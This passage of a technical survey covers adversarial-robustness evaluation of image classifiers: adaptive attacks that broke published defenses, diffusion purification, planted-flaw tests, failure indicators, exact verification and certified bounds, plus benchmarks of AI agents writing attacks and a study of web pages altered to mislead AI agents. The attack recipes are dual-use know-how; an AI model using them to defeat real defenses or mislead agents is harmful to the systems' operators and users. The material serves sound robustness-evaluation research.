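The 2020 results don't have this problem, because the developers of those models could not have tuned them against an attack that did not yet exist. The same score is weaker evidence for newer models. One recent defense gives every real class a decoy class and counts a prediction of the decoy as correct. AutoAttack pushes images toward the decoys and leaves accuracy at 58.61%. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 29.52% with an attack that also steers images away from the decoy.

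## Designing an attack for one particular defense

The attack that steers images away from decoy classes is an adaptive attack. Researchers designed it after the defense was complete, using what they knew about how the defense works. AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every model, while researchers design an adaptive attack around the part of one particular model that makes the usual searches fail.

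By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a new defense also tested it with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether these tests had become reliable. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. The inventors of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results. The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.

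### From the code to an attack

An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Read the defense's paper and, more carefully, its code, and write down what the model computes when it classifies an image.
2. Guess which component makes earlier attacks fail, and test the guess by switching that component off or replacing it with something simpler.
3. Write one loss that gradient steps can increase and that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
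4. Run PGD on this loss through the whole defense, with enough steps to converge.
5. If the attack fails, find out why, change the loss or the search, and try again.

The attack may use a simplified model to find its perturbations, but only errors by the complete, unmodified defense count.

A defense that is hard to explain may still be simple to compute. One of the thirteen came with extensive theory about a new training loss, but at test time the network only computes a list of features and picks the class whose fixed target point is closest to them. Tramèr and colleagues moved the features toward each wrong class's point in turn and reduced accuracy to under 0.5%. Another defense used three networks and four terms to score each class. Only one term differed much between classes, and PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to under 5%.

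The loss in step 3 should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Otherwise, even an optimizer that finds the global maximum could return an image that the model classifies correctly. A loss that sums one term for each part of the defense is risky because the total can rise while an essential term falls.

One detector's inventors had attacked it with a loss that combined four such terms. This defense rejects an image as suspicious if random noise changes the model's answer too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change that answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial image that the model classified with high confidence, then searched the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the images.

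### A loss that rises while the attack fails

Yin and colleagues (2020) trained one detector network for each CIFAR-10 class. Detector i gives a score h_i(x) that should be high for genuine images of class i and low for images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. In one version of the defense, the model's answer is the class with the highest score, but it rejects the image if that score is below a threshold τ. An attack has to produce a wrong answer that the model does not reject.

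Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to hold. It was simple, and its inventors had written an attack specifically for it, which maximized the highest score among the wrong classes:

$$L(x',y) = \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

Suppose the true class, "cat", has a score of 4, "dog" has 1, "frog" has 0, and τ is 2. One perturbation raises all three scores by 2, to 6, 3 and 2. The loss rises from 1 to 3, but the answer is still "cat". Another perturbation changes the scores to 2.1, 2.5 and 0. The model now accepts the image as a dog, yet the loss is only 2.5. Maximizing this loss would therefore select the first perturbation, even though it doesn't change the answer.

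The replacement fixes a target class t and measures its lead over the best other class:

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x')$$

With "dog" as the target, the lead is −3 at the original image and after the first perturbation, but 0.4 after the second. Once the lead reaches a small positive constant κ, the attack switches to maximizing h_t to get past the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of genuine images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

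In the other version of the defense, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the model then uses only that class's detector. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. If the fooled classifier picked "dog" but the "frog" detector had the highest of those scores, the attack used its perturbation budget on a detector that the model never used. Targeting the same class in both stages reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

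The two-stage loss can drop when the attack switches from the lead to the detector's score, so a program that keeps the point with the highest loss, as Auto-PGD does, might discard the better point. For the version without a separate classifier, an evaluator could instead maximize the smaller of L_t and h_t − τ, which is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much larger drop was unlikely because the detectors are ordinary networks that show no sign of masked gradients.

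### A calculation that loses the gradient

Verma and Swami (2019) gave each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trained a separate network to predict each digit. If the codeword is 0110 for "cat" and 1010 for "dog", the first network should output 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. The model picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. They hoped a perturbation would fool only a few of the networks, so that the code could correct their errors.

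Verma and Swami reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and took the downward trend as evidence against gradient masking. But at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so accuracy should have been no higher than 10%.

The cause was rounding errors in the code. Each network's raw score passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program then takes a logarithm, applies the usual conversion to probabilities, and takes another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. Much of this cancels mathematically, because logarithms undo exponentials, but computing it loses precision. If the raw score is 20, the sigmoid's output is about 0.999999998, which single precision rounds to 1. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s), so the computed slope is exactly zero.

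Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm that follows it from the attack and used the margin loss, which reduced accuracy to under 20%. They then targeted each wrong class separately, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that appeared during a run. This reduced accuracy to under 5%.

Other original evaluations had flaws that a reader could spot from the description of the attack. The perturbation limit is 0.01 for the first defense in this table and 8/255 for the others:

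| Defense | How it works | Flaw in the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks trained to differ in their predictions | Ten steps, too few to converge | 48.4% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Each layer keeps only its largest activations | Gradients that are valid only very close to the image | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | Averages the outputs for mixtures of the image with other images | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients | about 57% | 43.9% |
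| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels, then reconstructs the image | Used one random draw per gradient | 50% | 32% |

The k-winners-take-all defense by Xiao and colleagues still had an accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues broke it almost completely by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step.

### Changing the input or the model at test time

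Mixup inference and ME-Net both alter the image before classifying it. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net had passed demanding tests, including PGD with BPDA and random restarts, SPSA and the Boundary Attack. But restarts do not correct gradients that change with every random draw, and SPSA and the Boundary Attack work poorly when the model's output fluctuates. Averaging the gradient over 40 random draws at each step reduced accuracy to 32%, while the same kind of network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. Mixup inference was also no real improvement, since the network it was applied to had an accuracy of 42.5% without the defense.

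Some defenses run an optimization for every image they classify. A typical one does the reverse of an attack, adjusting the image to make the network more confident in its current answer. If a perturbation has already changed that answer, the adjustment only makes the network more confident in the wrong one. An attacker can therefore try ignoring the adjustment and attacking the network alone.

Standard tests work poorly on models that run an optimization on each input at test time, because the attack's gradients have to pass through the whole optimization. RobustBench generally excludes these models. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed a separate attack for each of nine such defenses. None was significantly more robust than a fixed network, and some were less robust than the network they were meant to protect,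 while taking more computation. Croce and colleagues still considered test-time defenses promising.

Simple changes to the input did no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested them on web-shop pages altered to mislead an AI agent. When the attacker did not know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise, but it fell to 8.3% and 12.1% when the attacker did. With only 60 test cases, these figures are uncertain by several points, but the drops are much larger than that.

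### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defense by Nie and colleagues, uses one to clean an image before classification. It adds enough noise to mask an adversarial perturbation, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients.

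An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Software normally stores all the intermediate results to do this, and they can exceed a graphics processor's memory. An evaluator can approximate the gradient by using fewer, longer steps, or can store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the rest. Recomputing gives a more accurate gradient but takes longer. *VideoPure* (2025) describes DiffAttack, which works through the chain of steps in segments to save memory. DiffAttack also adds a loss based on the intermediate images, because the gradient can vanish over such a long chain.

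The added noise is random, so the attack must also average over it. With 100 denoising steps, 20 random draws per gradient and 200 steps of PGD, a single run differentiates through 400,000 denoising steps for each image.

Later attacks lowered the measured robustness of diffusion purification. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes these defenses as particularly vulnerable to attacks with accurate gradients. Researchers still propose new versions, and evaluate them with varying quality. *NADD* (2026) uses 20 draws per gradient and tests 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about four percentage points, in addition to any error from adversarial examples the attack misses. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) computes gradients through the diffusion model but leaves out the defense's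 anti-aliasing step, which clips gradients. The attack may still work if that step changes the image very little, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness.

The choice of method can matter more than the amount of computation. *Keep It Real* first tried a limited attack that used another network as a stand-in for the diffusion model, and stopped after about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it spent producing training data for the stand-in. An attack that used gradients through the entire defense succeeded after about 96 GPU hours (two days on two GPUs). The result was still hard to measure because the defense sometimes misclassified, by chance, an image it had previously classified correctly.

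### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. The defense feeds a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, attaches a separate classifier to each of several intermediate layers, and combines the classifiers' logits with an operation called CrossMax. Its claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

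The defense had withstood AutoAttack. Its gradients also seemed informative, because attacks with no limit on the perturbation produced recognizable features of the target class, as they often do on robust networks.

CrossMax prevents a single layer from outvoting the others. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 9). The averages are 3 and 5, so a plain average would favor "dog" because of the third layer alone. CrossMax works differently:

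1. It subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0).
2. It subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is 0 for both classes here.
3. For each class it returns the k-th highest value. With k = 2, this is 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer is "cat".

The gradient comes from very few of the logits, which is a drawback for an attacker. Here it comes entirely from the second layer, so it gives PGD no information about how to change the other two.

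Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on this simpler model and tested them on the real defense. They added the other improvements one at a time, using 100 test images at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
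| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD with many steps already beat AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps partly made up for the randomness. Removing CrossMax caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The recognizable features were poor evidence of robustness, since a network can have interpretable gradients and still have very little of it.

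These results refute the claims for the released version of the defense. The original paper reports slightly higher robustness for larger models and for models that combine the defense with adversarial training, but Zhang and colleagues could not attack these because neither the models nor their training code was public.

In the first version of the re-evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The final perturbations could therefore be up to ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and using a separate program to check their size and run the unmodified defense on them.

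### Whether AI agents can do this work

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that experts must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool, "no matter how sophisticated", could evaluate defenses comprehensively. They argued that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This is a good reason not to trust a fixed test, but it does not rule out a program that reads a new defense and designs an attack for it. The argument also applies to any fixed set of methods a human expert might use.

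*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to automate the design of adaptive attacks. For each defense, its program searches through combinations of reusable attack parts, but it can only use parts that its designers supply. On ten of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it was about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger.

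A language model can also read a defense's code and write new code to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents do this. The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 suitable defenses with public code, and got the defenses from 46 papers to run. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of these, since some defenses had more than one. It also includes 24 simplified defenses from an online course, which use known ideas in code written to be easy to read.

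The agent receives the defense's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its value on unaltered images. Carlini and colleagues guided each agent through four tasks:

1. Make the defense run on an image.
2. Make it differentiable.
3. Attack it with FGSM.
4. Extend the attack to PGD.

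Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the March 2025 version, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures were therefore ordinary programming problems. None of the models could attack any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have.

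Other failures resembled the difficulties posed by the 2018 defenses. In one case, a step had no derivative, so an agent made up a gradient for it, the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right remedy. None of the models broke "Ensemble everything everywhere", although human researchers had already done so with known techniques. The only attack that ran to completion reduced the defense's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

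In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores for a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and for several agents combined:

| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Success on the simplified code poorly predicted success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost as good as Opus 4 at breaking the simplified defenses but broke fewer than half as many of the real ones.

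A perfect score on the real defenses is probably impossible because some of them are moderately robust. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its original accuracy under the best published attacks, so even those attacks would not count as successful under this rule. Scores could be too high if a model had seen published attacks on these defenses during training, but Carlini and colleagues thought this effect was small at the time because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

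These scores predate the models of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without access to those methods. This is evidence that automated attack design has improved, but it doesn't measure how many image defenses current agents can break.

Adaptive attacks no longer always require a human designer, as agents have broken more than a third of the real defenses in the benchmark. Relying on an agent alone is still risky, since a failed attack may only mean that the agent could not get the old code to run.

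### The objection that unlimited effort is unfair

Defenders sometimes reply that no system could withstand an opponent who knows everything about it, has unlimited time and always attacks after the defense is fixed. Real attackers have limited time and money, so a defense that makes attacks slow or expensive may be useful even if an expert can eventually break it.

A claim of robust accuracy covers every allowed perturbation, however long it takes to find. A defender who wants to claim only resistance to weaker attackers can specify the limit, such as 10,000 queries without access to the weights, and report accuracy under the strongest attack within that limit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that use a lot of computation as the default assumption in research on adversarial examples.

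Breaking a published defense has often taken only modest effort. All thirteen attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used known methods, and one of the defenses lost almost half of its reported accuracy when they tripled the step size. The agents in the March 2025 benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, though most of their attempts on real code failed. Once someone has written a successful attack, others can reuse it.

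Diffusion purification is a harder case because each attack takes so much computation. This may deter some attackers, but it also limits how thoroughly the defender can test the model. An evaluator who stops for lack of computation should report how much the attack used.

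## Measuring how much an attack misses

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if the same attack succeeds on a model known to have an adversarial example. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a test based on this idea in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They change a defended model just enough to create an adversarial example near each test image, then run the original attack on the changed model. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the unchanged model is weak evidence of robustness.

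### Planting a flaw

The test keeps every layer of the network except the last, since the earlier layers usually contain whatever makes the defense hard to attack. For each test image, the evaluator builds a new last layer:

1. Draw random images well inside the ball around the original, and add the original itself.
2. Draw one or more random images at the edge of the ball, at distance ε.
3. Run all of them through the earlier layers.
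4. Train a linear classifier on the results to answer "inside" for the first group and "edge" for the second. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
5. Rescale the new weights so that the logits cover the same range as in the original model.

Every image from step 2 is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the allowed distance of the original and the model classifies it differently. The rescaling keeps the test fair, since very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

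The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random points as the attack uses steps. If the random points do as well as the attack, a high score isn't evidence that the attack is strong. The evaluator can make the adversarial examples harder to find by adding more "inside" images or by moving the boundary between the two answers closer to the planted images. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and an attack that never reaches that point fails the test.

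Defenses that reject suspicious images need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted image must get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything on the new task. The second version therefore requires the attack to find a planted image that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The other two were new cases:

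- The attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. Its code had left the network's normalization layers in training mode, which changed the model during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and accuracy on the real defense fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions because it ignored the detector. A new attack that also imitated the features of a genuine image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

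The two evaluations that passed were flawed as well. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this bug because the altered model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing found more than 75% of the planted flaws, so the test was too easy.

A low score does not measure how many errors the attack missed on the real model, because the planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than the natural ones. It also does not invalidate the adversarial examples the attack did find. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses scored below 0.95 too, and a better attack might find more adversarial examples than they did.

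### Six indicators of a failing attack

A planted flaw shows that an attack is weak but not why. In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six measurements that an evaluator can take while running a gradient attack, each with a remedy:

| Indicator | What the evaluator looks for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Use BPDA, or compute the loss from the logits |
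| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points within 0.001 of the image | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | The last point is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | Keep the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
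| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified stand-in but not the real model | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Suppose the best loss found so far rises from 1 to 5 during a run, with 0.2 of that increase coming in the last ten steps. Those steps account for 0.2/4, or 5%, of the improvement, so the attack has probably not converged. The last indicator is one of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

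Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD programs of four widely used libraries. Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last point of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven defenses on 100 images each, using limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST, and applied the remedies:

| Defense | Main problems in the original attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
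|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished search | 48% | 0% |
| A detector by Yu and colleagues | Unfinished search, failure without a limit | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Success only on the stand-in | 74% | 1% |
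| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, failure without a limit | 75% | 3% |

As a control, they ran PGD on one ordinary network and one adversarially trained network. No indicator was active on either, and accuracy was 0% on the ordinary network and 48% on the adversarially trained one. On the k-winners-take-all defense, two indicators stayed active for some images after the repairs, which suggested that the accuracy estimate of 9% was still too high. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

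Automatic attacks needed the same checks. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss left the robust accuracy of the detector by Yu and colleagues at 68%, while cross-entropy reduced it to 3%. Defensive distillation showed the reverse, with a robust accuracy of 0% under DLR and 99% under cross-entropy.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked six robust CIFAR-10 models with Auto-PGD. On all six, the attack failed for some images even with no limit on the perturbation size. They called the evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong. Five of the models are on the RobustBench leaderboard, and none of them is among the four entries whose best known accuracy is more than a percentage point below their AutoAttack score. An attack may fail far from the original image and still search a small ball around it well. An attack can also miss adversarial examples without triggering any of the six indicators, as Pintor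 and colleagues point out.

### The path of a PGD run

In August 2026, Durgule, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of a PGD run shows how robust a model is. The study used one small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of gray 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one copy of the network normally and two partly on PGD images, with limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three restarts was as follows:

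| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| On PGD images, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| On PGD images, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss rose along similar curves for the two robust networks and ended at close values, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the number of steps before the first error reliably separates models of different robustness, while loss curves and the alignment of successive gradients do not.

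The evidence for this is weak. Durgule recorded runs at both limits but presents the curves only for ε = 0.1, where the two robust networks differ in robustness by only 2.3 points, so similar loss curves are expected. The large difference in robustness appears at 0.2. Average gradient alignment at the first step also differed. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged direction, it was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the other. The number of steps to failure largely repeats what robust accuracy measures, because an image counts as robust in a single run if it survives all 20 steps.

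An evaluator can still use failure times to tune an attack. If many images first fail in the last few steps, a longer run would probably fool more. The drift measured by Huang and colleagues is a better-supported warning of this kind because they tested it on 42 encoders.

### Solving a small network exactly

All these checks test the attack for weaknesses. For a small enough network, an evaluator can instead compute the worst perturbation and see exactly what the attack missed. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard in general, but many individual cases can be solved in practice.

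Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the network as a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u for every image in the ball, with l negative and u positive. Its output r then satisfies

$$r \ge 0,\qquad r \ge t,\qquad r \le u\,a,\qquad r \le t - l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

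The variable a selects which branch of the ReLU applies. If a = 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal t.

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the ball needs no switch, because its output is either always zero or always equal to its input. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 per image needed a switch at ε = 0.1.

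The solver handles the remaining switches by branch and bound. It first lets each a be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is easy to solve. Eliminating a from the constraints gives

$$r \le \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}$$

This is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The relaxed program allows every output the real network can produce and some that it cannot, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. If this maximum is too low to cause an error, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each.

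The triangle from the cut problem shows how this works. Let the loss be

$$g(x) = |x_1-x_2| + |x_2-x_3| + |x_3-x_1|$$

with inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model is wrong when g exceeds 2.5. The sum is always twice the difference between the largest and smallest input, so its maximum is 2 and the model is safe. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, with inputs d and −d between −1 and 1. The relaxation bounds them by (d + 1)/2 and (1 − d)/2, which add up to 1. The bound on g is therefore 3, too high to prove anything.

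The solver now splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Take the case x₁ ≥ x₂, where the bound is still 3, and split again on x₂ − x₃:

- If x₂ ≥ x₃, the first two terms add up to x₁ − x₃, which is at most 1. The third term is also at most 1, so g is at most 2, and this case is finished.
- If x₂ < x₃, the bound is still 3. A third split, on whether x₁ or x₃ is larger, makes every term exact and gives at most 2 in both cases.

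The solver handles the case x₁ < x₂ the same way. It has proved the model safe after six cases, one for each order of the three inputs. In a large network the number of cases can grow exponentially, but good bounds remove most of them early. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs, more than 95% of the images needed no splitting.

### Attacks against the true optimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer. The solver came from an earlier paper by Katz and colleagues, *Reluplex*. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons. For ten images and nine wrong classes each, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative gradient attack that looks for a small perturbation. They then called the solver repeatedly to find the true minimum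 to within 0.001.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. On these, the attack's perturbation averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a version of the network trained with PGD, the solver finished 81 cases, where the attack averaged 0.211 and the true minimum 0.193. For both networks, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's perturbation. In many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller, because the gradient had first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much, but taking a small step toward the true minimum did.

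Carlini and colleagues took the average gap as evidence that gradient attacks are close to optimal. But even a gap of this size can change a robust accuracy figure. An image whose closest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.193 is vulnerable within a budget of 0.2, but it would be counted as safe if the attack found nothing closer than 0.211.

The solver by Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and could settle every image in the MNIST test set for several networks. In this table, the last column gives the share of missed images among those that the model classified correctly before the attack but that have an adversarial example:

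| Network | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| The same, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| The same, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| The same, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

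A network's obscurity to PGD is its exact error minus its error under PGD. The exact values here range from 0.27 to 9.76 percentage points.

PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was almost at the edge of the ball. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and that region is probably small when the nearest example is barely inside the ball. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by training a network so that most of its adversarial examples lie just inside ε, which would make the network seem robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't.

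These figures do not apply directly to today's evaluations, because the networks are tiny by current standards and the convolutional ones were trained to make proofs easy. A combination of attacks with better losses would also probably miss fewer images. But the results show that PGD can miss a large share of the errors on networks that were not designed to hide their gradients.

### Bracketing the true share

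Solvers run out of time on larger networks, but a partial result is still useful. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images leaves 600 correctly classified, and a verifier proves that 450 of those have no adversarial example in the ball. The other 150 are undecided, so the true share of safe images is between 45% and 60%. Without the proofs, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, so the proofs narrow the range from 60 percentage points to 15.

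A stronger attack or a better verifier can only narrow the interval, the attack by lowering the upper end and the verifier by raising the lower end. An evaluator can therefore spend the remaining computing time on only the 150 undecided images. A complete verifier, such as branch and bound, would eventually settle all of them. An incomplete verifier computes a bound once and leaves the image undecided if the bound is too loose.

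Tjeng and colleagues stopped their solver after 20 minutes per image, which left a gap for some networks. Besides proofs, the solver also found adversarial examples that PGD had missed:

| Network | ε | Safe according to PGD | Upper bound from the solver | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs | 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs, trained on PGD images | 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
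| CIFAR-10, 6,244 ReLUs | 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 107,496 ReLUs | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

The smallest network has the widest gap and the largest has one of the narrowest, so size alone does not determine how hard the proof is. The number of ReLUs that can switch within the ball matters more. About 298 of the 500 could switch in the smallest network, against 1,906 of 107,496 in the largest, whose training had favored ReLUs that do not switch. Setting the smallest weights of the 500-ReLU network to zero also narrowed the gap. In one version, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.2, while the error rate on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

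### Why a bound can be loose

The verifiers that need the least compute use interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track that y₁ and y₂ cannot both be at their highest. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

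Linear relaxations keep more of this information. Weng and colleagues enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,t \;\le\; \max(0,t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l)$$

Their method bounds an output from above by replacing each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. Substituting these lines layer by layer turns the network into one linear function of the image, and the formula for a linear model gives its maximum over the ball. The method certifies the image if the bound shows that no wrong logit can exceed the true one.

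On small networks, the radius that Weng and colleagues could certify was two to three times smaller than the exact one, but their method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. On small MNIST networks trained without any defense, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm was less than half the true distance. If the certified radius is half the true one, a network that is safe up to ε = 0.1 can be certified only up to 0.05, and its certified accuracy at 0.1 might be zero.

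A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is vulnerable or that the bound is loose. Newer methods tighten the bound by using gradient ascent to adjust the slope of each lower line between 0 and 1. Any choice of slopes in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

### Certifying with random noise

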